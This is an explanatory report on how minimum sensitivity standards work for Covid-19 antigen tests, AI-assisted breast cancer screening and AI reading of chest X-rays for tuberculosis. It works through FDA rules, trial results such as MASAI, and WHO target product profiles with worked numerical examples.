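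The main American evidence comes from a study that enrolled 7,361 people without symptoms between October 2021 and February 2022. *Design and implementation of a digital site-less clinical study* describes its methods. Participants took an antigen test and a molecular test (which detects genetic material, as PCR does) every 48 hours for 15 days. Of the 492 who tested positive for the virus, 154 had begun the study with no symptoms and a negative result. Data from those 154 are the most useful, because the researchers could follow their infections almost from the start.

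For BinaxNOW's clearance, Innolitics lists 5,609 eligible participants from this research and gives a sensitivity of 92.2 percent for two tests, counting from day 0. But people who began without symptoms could develop them during the study, and Innolitics does not say whether the figure covers those who did, those who did not, or both. The result is good evidence that a second test helps, but it does not establish that two tests find 80 percent of infections in people who never have symptoms. In its summary, the FDA concludes more modestly that testing again after a negative result reduces the risk of a false negative.

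In practice, few people repeat the test. *Characteristics Influencing Adherence to SARS-CoV-2 Serial Antigen Testing* covers about 1.74 million episodes in which a person with symptoms had a negative first test. Only 29,315 (1.7 percent) included a second antigen test, and 24.9 percent of those second tests were positive. People who still suspected Covid-19 were probably the most likely to test again, so that share would be lower if everyone did. Some repeat tests may also have gone unrecorded. But if a test detects 60 percent of infections and only 1.7 percent of people with a negative result repeat it, its cumulative sensitivity rises to about 60.4 percent, compared with 84 percent if they all did. A cumulative figure from a study in which participants test on schedule is therefore a poor guide to how many infections the same test will detect once it is on sale.

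### The rule after the emergency

Antigen tests began to move to ordinary clearance in March 2023, when the FDA classified Quidel's Sofia 2 test as a new type of device, which let later products use it as a predicate. The agency added the requirements for tests used in clinics to the federal code in June 2026, through *Medical Devices; Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Classification of the Simple Point-of-Care Device* (Federal Register, 2026). Unlike the rule for triage software, this one includes figures.

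eCFR's *Simple point-of-care device* gives companies two ways to qualify. They can show a lower confidence bound for sensitivity of at least 80 percent and take precautions, such as labelling negative results as presumptive, or show a lower bound of at least 70 percent and take additional precautions, such as telling people to test again. The rule for home tests, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 21*, dates from July 2026 and requires a lower bound above 70 percent and additional precautions.

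| Standard | Minimum sensitivity | Applies to | Role of repeat testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency template, 2021 | 80%, or 80% cumulative | the estimate | can make up for a weak test |
| Clinic tests | 80% | the lower bound | optional |
| Clinic tests with added precautions | 70% | the lower bound | one possible precaution |
| Home tests | above 70% | the lower bound | one possible precaution |

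The 70 percent minimum is generally no looser than the old standard, because it applies to the lower bound of the estimate. A test that found 24 of 30 infections would have met the emergency standard, but its lower bound of 63 percent fails both of the new ones. Finding 80 of 100 gives a lower bound of about 71 percent, enough for a home test. The new rule for home tests is therefore close to requiring the old 80 percent in more than three times as many infected people. But the accuracy requirements no longer include a cumulative minimum, so a company can offer repeat testing as a precaution without showing that it brings the total to 80 percent.

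The rule for clinic tests also sets no minimum specificity, so the FDA guards against false positives by judging whether a product's performance is appropriate for its use. BinaxNOW, which the agency cleared in June 2025, gave negative results for 384 of 390 uninfected people.

BinaxNOW detected 186 of 214 infections, or 86.9 percent, with a lower bound of 81.7 percent, so it met the stricter of the two standards for clinic tests. This total combines 71 of 87 infections before the Omicron variant and 115 of 127 during Omicron. The earlier result alone would have a lower bound of about 72 percent. Although the test passed at 80 percent, its instructions still require people with a negative result to test again after at least 48 hours or have a molecular test.

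On 26 December 2026, the US health department will end the declaration that allows emergency authorisation of Covid-19 tests, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026). After that, the 80 percent sensitivity target in the FDA's template, and the option of reaching it over several tests, will no longer apply to new Covid-19 products.

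## Breast screening: comparing software with current readers

Breast screening has no reference test that researchers can give to every participant, as they can with PCR in a study of antigen tests. Radiologists look for signs of cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, but only a biopsy (a tissue sample examined in a laboratory) can confirm the disease, and nobody would take biopsies from tens of thousands of healthy women. Researchers therefore wait to see which women with a clear mammogram are later diagnosed with cancer. They usually judge new software by whether it does at least as well as the radiologists who read the scans now. In most European programmes, the comparison is with double reading, in which two radiologists assess each mammogram.

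### Cancers that appear between rounds

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screen. Programmes use these cancers to estimate how many they missed:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The formula gives only a rough estimate. It counts every interval cancer as a miss, including some that grew after the mammogram and that no reader could have seen. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found signs of cancer in only 31 percent. The formula can also leave out real misses, because a slow-growing cancer that readers overlooked may cause no symptoms before the next round,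 when the programme will count it as found.

Measured sensitivity depends heavily on the length of follow-up. Britain screens women every three years, and Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed 115,973 British women for up to 39 months. Screening had found 876 cancers, another 336 appeared before the next round, and that round found 789. The programme's sensitivity was about 72 percent by the usual formula, which counts only the 336 as misses, and about 44 percent if the 789 also count.

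### The Swedish trial

The largest randomised trial of software in breast screening to have reported results is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which ran at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women, nearly all attending routine screening, entered the trial (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). A computer assigned half of them to ordinary double reading and half to reading with help from a program called Transpara.

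Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to examine the mammogram themselves before displaying the marks. They were also told to recall women with scores in about the top 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent of these women, so the sensitivity of this arm depended on the radiologists' judgement as well as the program.

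*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers.

| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
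| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29 percent more cancers in the software group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. The software group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48). Sensitivity was higher with the software across age groups and levels of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, where tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray, sensitivity was 71.1 percent with the software and 60 percent without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

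The main limit on these results is the trial's narrow setting. It used one make of mammography machine and one program, in a country where radiologists recall few women, and most of the 16 radiologists who took part read more than 5,000 mammograms a year.

### Ordinary care would fail an 80 percent floor

Standard double reading in MASAI found 73.8 percent of cancers, and the upper end of its confidence interval was below 80 percent. The care that Swedish women already receive would therefore not have met a fixed 80 percent minimum. The software arm's estimate was half a percentage point above that minimum, but the arm would have fallen short if the minimum applied to the lower confidence bound, as it does for many triage programs.

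Screening sensitivity in other countries is similar to Sweden's. In *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 women in the Copenhagen region, the two individual readers had sensitivities of 65.6 and 61.6 percent, and their consensus had a sensitivity of 72.0 percent. The German programme reported 69.9 to 71.7 percent with double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography in a UK cohort* reports 409 cancers found at screening at one British site and 205 found in the following three years, a sensitivity of about 67 percent. Sensitivity there was 75.0 percent for women with the least dense breasts and 51.3 percent for those with the densest.

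The 80 percent minimum for cmTriage, a program that sorts mammograms, came from a benchmark of American breast screening. In data from the University of California, San Francisco, radiologists recalled 716 of the 864 women diagnosed with cancer within 12 months, or 82.9 percent (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*). American radiologists can look better in such figures partly because a one-year follow-up includes fewer interval cancers than a follow-up of two or three years. The radiologists in this data also recalled 8.7 percent of all women, compared with 1.9 percent under double reading in Sweden, and had three-dimensional images for some women. A benchmark of 80 percent is meaningful only when reported with the length of follow-up and the recall rate.

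Health systems mostly use such benchmarks to check individual doctors. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* describes comparing a radiologist with an absolute cut-off from national benchmarks to find outliers, and warns that the results are imprecise for doctors who read few scans. They are imprecise even for busy radiologists. At the Swedish rate of cancer, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 34 women with cancer. Finding 25 of them gives a sensitivity of 74 percent, with an interval from about 57 to 85 percent, a range consistent with either a poor reader or an excellent one.

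Because cancers are rare in screening, Britain tests its readers on a shared set of cases through a scheme called PERFORMS. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) used the scheme's records to compare a commercial program with 1,258 trained readers on 1,200 mammograms. Using the same cases allows readers to be compared with each other, but it cannot measure a screening programme's sensitivity in ordinary practice.

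### How much worse is acceptable

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by no more than a stated amount, called the margin. It therefore did not have to meet a fixed minimum.

Suppose current readers find 74 percent of cancers and researchers allow a margin of 5 percentage points. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity (new method minus current readers) lies above −5. If it finds 73 percent in a large study, with an interval from −4 to +2, it passes. If it finds the same 73 percent in a smaller study, the interval might run from −8 to +6, and it fails. A method that finds 71 percent in a very large study, with an interval from −4 to −2, also passes, although it is almost certainly worse than the readers it would replace.

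In this example the margin sets a floor of 69 percent. Where readers find 85 percent of cancers, the same margin sets a floor of 80 percent. The floor therefore varies with local practice, but someone still has to decide how many extra missed cancers are acceptable, just as they would when setting a fixed floor.

The margin in MASAI allowed an interval cancer rate up to 20 percent higher than with double reading. Double reading had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the limit was about 2.11, or 35 more for every 100,000 women screened. If the total number of cancers had stayed the same, a rate at that limit would have meant a sensitivity of about 69 percent. A health service that accepts the margin accepts that risk in return for nearly halving the reading workload, and another service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably refuse.

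The software arm had 12 percent fewer interval cancers than the control arm, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed narrowly, since the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20. Two more interval cancers in the software arm would have raised the upper end to about 1.21. The trial would also have failed on the same data if the margin had been 15 percent instead of 20. The interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that the software reduces interval cancers.

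Interval cancers are rare, so a stricter margin requires a much larger trial. The MASAI team calculated that it needed 100,000 women for a margin of 20 percent. By the usual approximation, a margin of 10 percent would have required nearly four times as many. The margin therefore partly reflects how large a trial a health service can run, which is unrelated to how much harm a missed cancer does.

A minimum set relative to current practice can also fall over time. If the new method finds 69 percent of cancers and becomes standard practice, the next one has to find only 64 percent, and the one after that 59 percent. A fixed minimum prevents this, and so would a rule that every new method be compared with the original double reading.

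Software can pass a test for cancer detection and still raise too many false alarms. In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, software cleared the low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026) reports that workload fell by 63.6 percent and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the recall rate rose by 14.8 percent, too much to pass the trial's non-inferiority test.

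### Software as the second reader in Britain

Kelly and colleagues tested Google's mammography software as a possible replacement for the second human reader. They ran it on past scans from five British screening services and compared it with the first reader, allowing a margin of 5 percentage points on both sensitivity and specificity. The study's management group had agreed the margin in advance.

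When the researchers counted every cancer in the 39 months, the software's sensitivity was 54.1 percent and the first reader's was 43.7 percent. Specificity was 94.3 percent for the software and 95.2 percent for the first reader. When they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, the software's sensitivity was 91.3 percent. The software would therefore fall short of an 80 percent floor under the first definition of a case and comfortably exceed it under the second.

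The study also simulated double reading with the software as the second reader. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46 percent, but arbitration, in which senior readers settle disagreements, rose by 60 percent. Total reading time fell by 32 percent. About 18 to 20 percent more cancers went forward in the simulation, but it cannot show whether the arbitrators would have agreed to recall those women.

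The researchers used older scans to choose a separate cut-off for each service, taking the one that gave the highest sensitivity within what the service could tolerate clinically and operationally. In late 2023 and early 2024, they ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care. Within about two weeks it was flagging 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers were flagging 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The scans used to set the cut-offs were about eight years old, and the mammography machines, the readers' habits and the mix of patients had all changed since.

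Nobody could yet know which of the flagged women had cancer, so the researchers reset the cut-offs by recall rate. They aimed to keep the software's rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and arbitration below 2.5 times its usual level. The first reader's recall rate was 4.7 percent at both services. The software's rate fell to 6.7 percent at one, which met the target, but was still 10 percent at the other.

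A sensitivity floor would have been little help here, because the whole trial run included 73 cancers found at screening and the interval cancers would take three years to appear. A service that installs new software can measure its workload within days but needs years to measure the software's sensitivity, so in practice the workload limit sets the cut-off. England launched a larger test in November 2026, a £10 million programme that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)).

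### An 80 percent floor for ruling out scans

Software that clears mammograms without a human reading them carries a further risk, because its misses add to those of the radiologists. Bernstein and colleagues simulated this approach on the 114,229 San Francisco mammograms using Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. Their results for each cut-off show what an 80 percent floor would allow. The table assumes that the radiologists read the remaining scans as they had before.

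| Cut-off | Scans nobody reads | Cancers the software passes on | Cancers found in the end | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 0% | all 864 | 716 (82.9%) | 9,176 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 815 (94.3%) | 686 (79.4%) | 6,732 |
| 0.14 | 65% | 694 (80.3%) | 611 (70.7%) | 4,270 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 641 (74.2%) | 575 (66.6%) | 3,373 |

At a cut-off of 0.14, the software meets an 80 percent sensitivity floor, but the service finds 105 fewer cancers than it did without the software. That floor is far too low for a tool whose negative results nobody checks, although the software removes two thirds of the reading and more than half of the false alarms.

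Bernstein and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the cut-off. One takes the point with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which here was 0.20. The other looks for the point at which the service misses no more cancers overall than before. This depends on radiologists doing better when they have fewer scans to read and a larger share of them contain cancer. If they found 30 percent of the cancers they used to miss among the remaining scans, they would find about 39 more at a cut-off of 0.05, which would make up for the 30 lost. The researchers say the 30 percent is hypothetical. Without some such gain, every row of the table shows fewer cancers found than under ordinary care.

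### When finding more cancers does not help

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused a woman any trouble. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and she then gets surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy or drugs, that she did not need.

Overdiagnosis raises sensitivity. If software had found 50 harmless cancers in addition to the 262 cancers detected by screening in the MASAI control group, with the 93 interval cancers unchanged, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8 to 77.0 percent without benefiting any woman. A tool can therefore get closer to a minimum sensitivity target by detecting harmless cancers.

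Part of the gain in sensitivity in MASAI could come from detecting cancers that would not otherwise have appeared before the next screening round. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of cancers in both groups, but the software group had 420 diagnosed cancers, including interval cancers, and the control group had 355. Some of the 65 additional cancers would presumably have surfaced in later rounds, and some perhaps never. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Even with no fall in interval cancers, the software group would have reached a sensitivity of 78.4 percent.

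Outside experts, in an early comment on the trial reported by medwireNews (2023), asked whether the extra in-situ cancers were overdiagnosis. In-situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never will. Hernström and colleagues found 68 with the software and 45 without. They point out that none of the increase was in low-grade cancers of the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless, and that 12 of the 21 extra duct cancers were high-grade. They concede that the other nine, which were intermediate-grade, could add to overdiagnosis.

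The evidence from invasive cancers is more mixed. The software group had 53 more of them, mostly small and with no spread to the lymph nodes, and 33 of the 53 were grade I, the least aggressive. But the software group also had ten more triple-negative cancers, a fast-growing type, and fewer large interval cancers, which is what useful early detection should produce. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit. That seems the likelier explanation for most of them, but the two groups had almost the same number of cancers at stage 2 or above at screening, 73 and 76. If the software mainly leads to earlier diagnosis, later screening rounds should find fewer advanced cancers among the women it screened.

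### What a comparison inherits

The worse the current readers are, the easier it is for software to match them. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the first reader found 43.7 percent of all cancers over 39 months, and a program that found 39 percent could have passed. British readers found a much higher share of the cancers visible at the time, but a service with careless readers would give software an easy test without knowing it.

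Current readers also affect which cancers are found. Women they recall have further tests, but women flagged only by the software do not, so their cancers are counted only if they are found later. Long follow-up partly corrects this. In Kelly's data, the software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of those found at the next screening round. However, it marked the exact location of the later cancer in only 58 and 53 percent of these cases, respectively, so some of its correct flags may have been luck.

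Some places have too few readers to compare software with. Mexico, where radiologists are scarce, tried training radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, to help interpret mammograms. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* describes 15 of them, none of whom had read mammograms before. Where women would otherwise go unscreened, there are no current readers to set a non-inferiority margin against, so a health ministry needs an absolute standard or an estimate of the benefit over no screening. An 80 percent sensitivity floor would be a poor choice because it would reject software that did exactly as well as two Swedish radiologists.

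## Tuberculosis screening: the WHO's three sets of targets

Many countries with a shortage of radiologists also have a lot of tuberculosis (TB), a curable bacterial infection that mostly affects the lungs. About 10.8 million people developed it in 2023, and health services diagnosed 8.2 million. To find more of the undiagnosed cases, programmes screen prisons, poor city districts and patients' families, often using software to read chest X-rays. People who screen positive then have a diagnostic test, usually on sputum (phlegm coughed up from the lungs).

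The WHO set accuracy targets for tuberculosis screening in 2014, and researchers came to treat that single pair of figures as the minimum standard for X-ray software. In 2025 the WHO replaced the pair with three sets of targets, one of which requires a sensitivity of only 60 percent.

### How the 2014 target spread

WHO's *High priority target product profiles for new tuberculosis diagnostics* (2014) reported the first figures, which came from a meeting in Geneva. A triage test was to have a sensitivity of at least 90 percent and a specificity of at least 70 percent. Triage is for people who have come to a clinic, typically 10 to 20 percent of whom have TB. Among people whom a programme seeks out for screening, the share is usually below 5 percent, according to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*.

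The evidence summary supports WHO's 2021 recommendation that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. Evaluators set each of three programs to the cut-off that gave 90 percent sensitivity, then compared the program's specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. The results overlapped so much that WHO's advisers saw little difference between the software and human readers.

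Researchers later used both 2014 figures as a standard. Pape, Gulma and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission*, call them "minimally acceptable criteria" and planned to exclude any test that missed either one. *Evaluation of an ultra-portable X-ray system with automated interpretation*, a study of 3,399 Brazilian prisoners, was designed to test whether a portable machine and a program from Lunit would meet both. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, chose the cut-off at which the program's sensitivity matched the WHO target, so only its specificity could miss its target.

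The 2014 targets suit clinics much better than villages. When a test just meets them, one in four people it flags has TB at 10 percent prevalence, but only one in 34 does at 1 percent.

### Working back from the whole pathway

WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) derives the accuracy a test needs from two goals for screening. First, the whole pathway, from the first screening test to the final diagnosis, should find at least 60 percent of the TB cases among the people screened. Second, at least 5 percent of the people sent for diagnostic testing should have TB. Researchers have evaluated the diagnostic tests in groups with about that prevalence, and at a much lower prevalence a larger share of the positive results would be wrong.

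The second condition limits false alarms to 19 for each case detected. This is the rule Pepe and colleagues use for biomarkers, with a risk threshold of 5 percent. When prevalence is 1 percent, sensitivity must be at least 5.2 times the false-positive rate, so a test with 90 percent sensitivity needs a specificity of about 83 percent. When prevalence is 0.25 percent, sensitivity must be at least 21 times the false-positive rate, so a test with 95 percent sensitivity needs a specificity of about 95.5 percent. The modellers fixed either sensitivity or specificity and solved for the other at prevalences from 1 percent down to 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, none of their hypothetical tests met both conditions.

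The first condition applies to the product of the sensitivities of several steps. If the diagnostic test finds 85 percent of the cases that reach it, the screening steps together have to pass on at least 71 percent of all cases, because 0.71 × 0.85 is about 0.60.

Three kinds of test came out of the modelling. For each, WHO sets a minimum accuracy for populations with a prevalence as low as 1 percent, and an optimal accuracy for populations with a prevalence as low as 0.25 percent. Each pair of figures in the table gives sensitivity first, then specificity.

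| Kind of test | Minimum (1% prevalence) | Optimal (0.25% prevalence) | Highest price, minimum and optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on both measures, used alone | 90%, 80% | 95%, 95% | $3, $1 |
| Sensitive, combined with a second screening test | 90%, 60% | 95%, 85% | $2, $1 |
| Specific, used alone | 60%, 98% | 70%, 98% | $2, $1 |

For the second kind, the modellers used a chest X-ray with 85 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity as the other screening test. Only people who test positive on both go on to diagnosis.

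### The sums for 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people are screened for TB and 10 of them have it. The table shows who would go on to diagnostic testing under each minimum, with the 2014 target for comparison.

| Screening step | People sent for diagnosis | Of whom have TB | Share with TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 target: 90%, 70% | 306 | 9 | 2.9% |
| 90%, 80% | 207 | 9 | 4.3% |
| 90%, 60%, then X-ray | 126 | 7.7 | 6.0% |
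| 60%, 98% | 26 | 6 | 23% |

The first of the new minimums narrowly misses the 5 percent condition, which would require a specificity of 83 percent rather than 80 percent. The third exceeds the condition by a wide margin. At 60 percent sensitivity, a test would need a specificity of only about 88.5 percent to meet it, so requiring 98 percent mainly reduces the number of diagnostic tests. Per 1,000 people screened, a programme using the third profile would need 181 fewer diagnostic tests than one using the first, but would miss three more cases.

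The optimal tests do about as well in a population with much less disease. Among 10,000 people, 25 of whom have TB, the first would send about 520 people for diagnosis and the second about 470. Of those sent, 4.5 and 4.3 percent respectively would have TB. The third would send 217, of whom about 8 percent would have it.

WHO's chart of the minimums gives the same shares of people going on to diagnosis, after rounding (20, 12.5 and 2.5 percent). But it shows 72 percent of cases remaining after the two-step screen, when 90 percent of 85 percent is 76.5 percent. Overlap between the two tests cannot explain the difference. If one test misses 10 percent of cases and the other 15 percent, together they miss at most 25 percent, so both tests must detect at least 75 percent. The 72 percent figure would fit an X-ray sensitivity of 80 percent. The discrepancy is small, but it removes nearly all of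 the pathway's margin. With a diagnostic test that finds 85 percent of cases, the pathway finds 65 percent of all cases if 76.5 percent get through screening, and 61 percent if 72 percent do.

The chart also shows the final result of each pathway. The first finds 80 percent of cases, the second 60 percent and the third 50 percent, so WHO had to make an exception to its 60 percent condition for the third. Under the first pathway, 1.2 percent of everyone screened, or 12 people in 1,000, are diagnosed with TB. Only 8 of those 12 have the disease, out of 10 people with TB in the whole group, so about four people would begin months of treatment they do not need.

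### When a less sensitive test finds more cases

A test can only find TB in people who take it. X-ray screening needs a machine, power and trained staff, and even portable machines do not reach everyone. WHO accepts a sensitivity of 60 percent for a test that is cheap and simple enough to use in places that current tools do not reach, and says that a test with this sensitivity would have no value unless it reached those places.

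In a hypothetical district of 10,000 people where 1 percent have TB, a mobile X-ray team with a screening sensitivity of 90 percent that reached 4,000 people would flag 36 of the 40 cases among them. Health workers going door to door with a swab test of 60 percent sensitivity would flag 48 of 80 cases if they reached 8,000 people. The less sensitive test finds more cases as long as it reaches more than 1.5 times as many people, since 90 ÷ 60 is 1.5. In this example it would also raise fewer false alarms, about 160 compared with 790, if each test had the minimum specificity WHO sets for it.

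The example assumes that TB is equally common everywhere in the district. If it is more common among people the X-ray team cannot reach, the case for the swab is stronger. But using the swab instead of the X-ray would find 12 fewer cases among the 4,000 people both can reach. The best plan is to X-ray those people and swab the other 4,000, which finds 60 cases in total.

Existing screening also finds few cases in many places. In *Choosing algorithms for TB screening*, van't Hoog, Onozaki and Lonnroth (2014) estimated that asking people about a prolonged cough finds 32 percent of cases when a rapid molecular test follows, and 22 percent when microscopy follows. One reason is that about half of the people with TB in national surveys report no symptoms. A pathway that finds 50 percent of cases would be a large improvement on either.

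WHO makes a similar argument in its separate targets for diagnostic tests. In modelling reported in *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025), less accurate tests can find as many cases as the present standard if they are easier to get. According to a later *Correction* (2025), the published trade-off between accuracy and access assumes a prevalence of 10 percent, so it describes clinic patients rather than a community with little TB.

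### What X-ray software achieves

Under the 2025 minimums, most X-ray programs with published results would qualify as one of two screening steps, but not as the only one. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* covered 1,392 adults with a cough of at least two weeks at health centres in five countries, and 22 percent had TB. At a sensitivity of 90 percent, the program CAD4TB had a specificity of 70.3 percent, just enough for the 2014 target but well short of 80 percent. Two blood tests had specificities of 65.1 and 49.7 percent.

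Results were worse in community screening. *Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis* reports a specificity of 62 percent at a sensitivity of 90 percent, with sputum tests as the reference standard. At 1 percent prevalence, software this accurate would send 385 of every 1,000 people for diagnosis, of whom 2.3 percent would have TB. With radiologists' judgements as the reference standard instead, the specificity rose to 84 percent and the software met the target. But matching a radiologist is easier than detecting TB, because a case that both the software and the radiologist miss counts as a correct negative.

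Three combinations of two tests met WHO targets in the five-country study, but adding a second test to software does not always help. IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026) covers research in which adding a blood test for inflammation to the software brought no benefit.

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest recent comparison of products. It covers 12 commercial programs, tested on X-rays of 774 participants in a South African survey, 258 of whom had TB by sputum tests. The developers had no access to the images beforehand. Lunit and Nexus had an AUC near 0.9, several others were between 0.8 and 0.9, and XrayAME, RADIFY and TiSepX-TB were below 0.8. The sample included only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, because the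 survey had not taken sputum from anyone else. Specificity would probably be higher in the general population, where more lungs look normal.

The scores have no common scale. Some manufacturers recommend a cut-off of 0.5, the midpoint. The median score among people with TB was 0.95 for JF CXR-2 but 0.46 for ChestEye and 0.45 for XrayAME, so that cut-off would have missed more than half of the cases with ChestEye or XrayAME. With JF CXR-2, it would have found more than three quarters of the cases but also flagged more than a quarter of the people without TB. Cut-offs also differed between versions of one product, so a software update can change a programme's sensitivity even if the cut-off stays the same. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, note that companies regularly release new versions and that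 nobody had independently compared Lunit's versions before.

All 12 products generally did worst in older people, people with HIV and people who had had TB before. HIV can change how the disease looks on an X-ray, and Scott (2025) notes that chest X-rays have low specificity where HIV and earlier TB are common. In the South African sample, 35 percent of the people with TB had had it before, and 25 percent had HIV. In Zambia, 37 percent of participants had HIV and 24 percent reported earlier TB. A cut-off that gives 90 percent sensitivity overall can therefore give lower sensitivity in the groups with the most to lose from a missed case. Qin and colleagues looked for a separate cut-off for each group.

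WHO considers more than the 2014 target when it approves individual products. In its draft requirements (WHO, 2024), it asks manufacturers to compare their software with at least three radiologists as well as with sputum results, and to justify a non-inferiority margin, as breast screening trials do. For a screening study at 2 percent prevalence, it recommends more than 15,350 participants, including about 307 with TB. In June 2025 WHO approved six products after an independent evaluation, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). None of the approvals covers children under 15.

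### Choosing a cut-off in Manila

WHO advises programmes against using one cut-off everywhere, for much the same reason that fixed cut-offs fail when triage software is used on new scans. A programme that wanted to set its own cut-off at 90 percent sensitivity, plus or minus 5 percentage points, would need about 138 confirmed cases, according to a calculation Qin and colleagues took from a calibration toolkit. At 1 percent prevalence, it would have to give the diagnostic test to about 13,800 people, including everyone whose X-ray looks normal, which few programmes could afford.

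*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a cheaper method used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Radiologists on site were referring 35 percent of people for a sputum test, so the team chose a CAD4TB cut-off of 25, on a scale from 0 to 100, to refer the same share. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5 percent, and the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later the referral rate was 32.6 percent, and 4.9 percent of everyone screened had a positive sputum test. The team consulted staff and raised the cut-off again, to 32. The referral rate then fell below 25 percent, and the share of people screened who had a positive test fell to 4.2 percent.

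If the people screened before and after the last change were similar, raising the cut-off avoided at least 76 referrals and missed 7 cases per 1,000 people screened, or about 11 referrals avoided for each case missed. The project could not measure its sensitivity, because people below the cut-off had no sputum test. Before the change, roughly 15 percent of the people it referred had TB, three times the share that WHO asks for. Judged by WHO's 5 percent condition alone, the team could have lowered the cut-off instead of raising it. The number of sputum tests the project could handle limited how low the cut-off could go, much as recall rates set the cut-off in the British breast screening services. Over the year, the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

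### Doubts about the model

The modellers multiplied the accuracy of one step by that of the next. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* objects that sensitivity depends on which part of the range from mild to severe disease each test detects, and on how much two tests overlap. For the two-step screen, this overlap makes a modest difference, because between 75 and 85 percent of cases will test positive on both tests however much they overlap.

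Overlap among false alarms matters much more. In the modelled screen, the first test flags 40 percent of people without TB and the X-ray flags 30 percent of those, so 12 percent go on to diagnosis. But pneumonia, for example, could cause a positive blood test for inflammation and also show on the X-ray. In the worst case, everyone without TB whom the X-ray flags also tests positive on the first test. Then 30 percent of people without TB would go on to diagnosis, and the share of people sent for diagnosis who have TB would fall from 6 to about 2.5 percent. The assumed accuracy of the X-ray also came from surveys of people already screened for symptoms, whereas the new tests are for use whether or not people have symptoms.

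A harder problem is the diagnostic test at the end of the pathway. The results in WHO's chart imply that it finds about 85 percent of the cases that reach it. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, researchers followed 483 South Africans who lived with TB patients. At the start 23 of them had TB, but a single routine sputum sample identified only 7. The researchers found the other 16 by inducing them to cough up further samples. If diagnosis worked that badly in ordinary screening, even a perfect screening test could not bring the pathway's sensitivity near 60 percent. The number of cases is small, and the ones that took several samples to find were probably milder, so this result is more a warning than an estimate of how diagnosis performs in ordinary screening.

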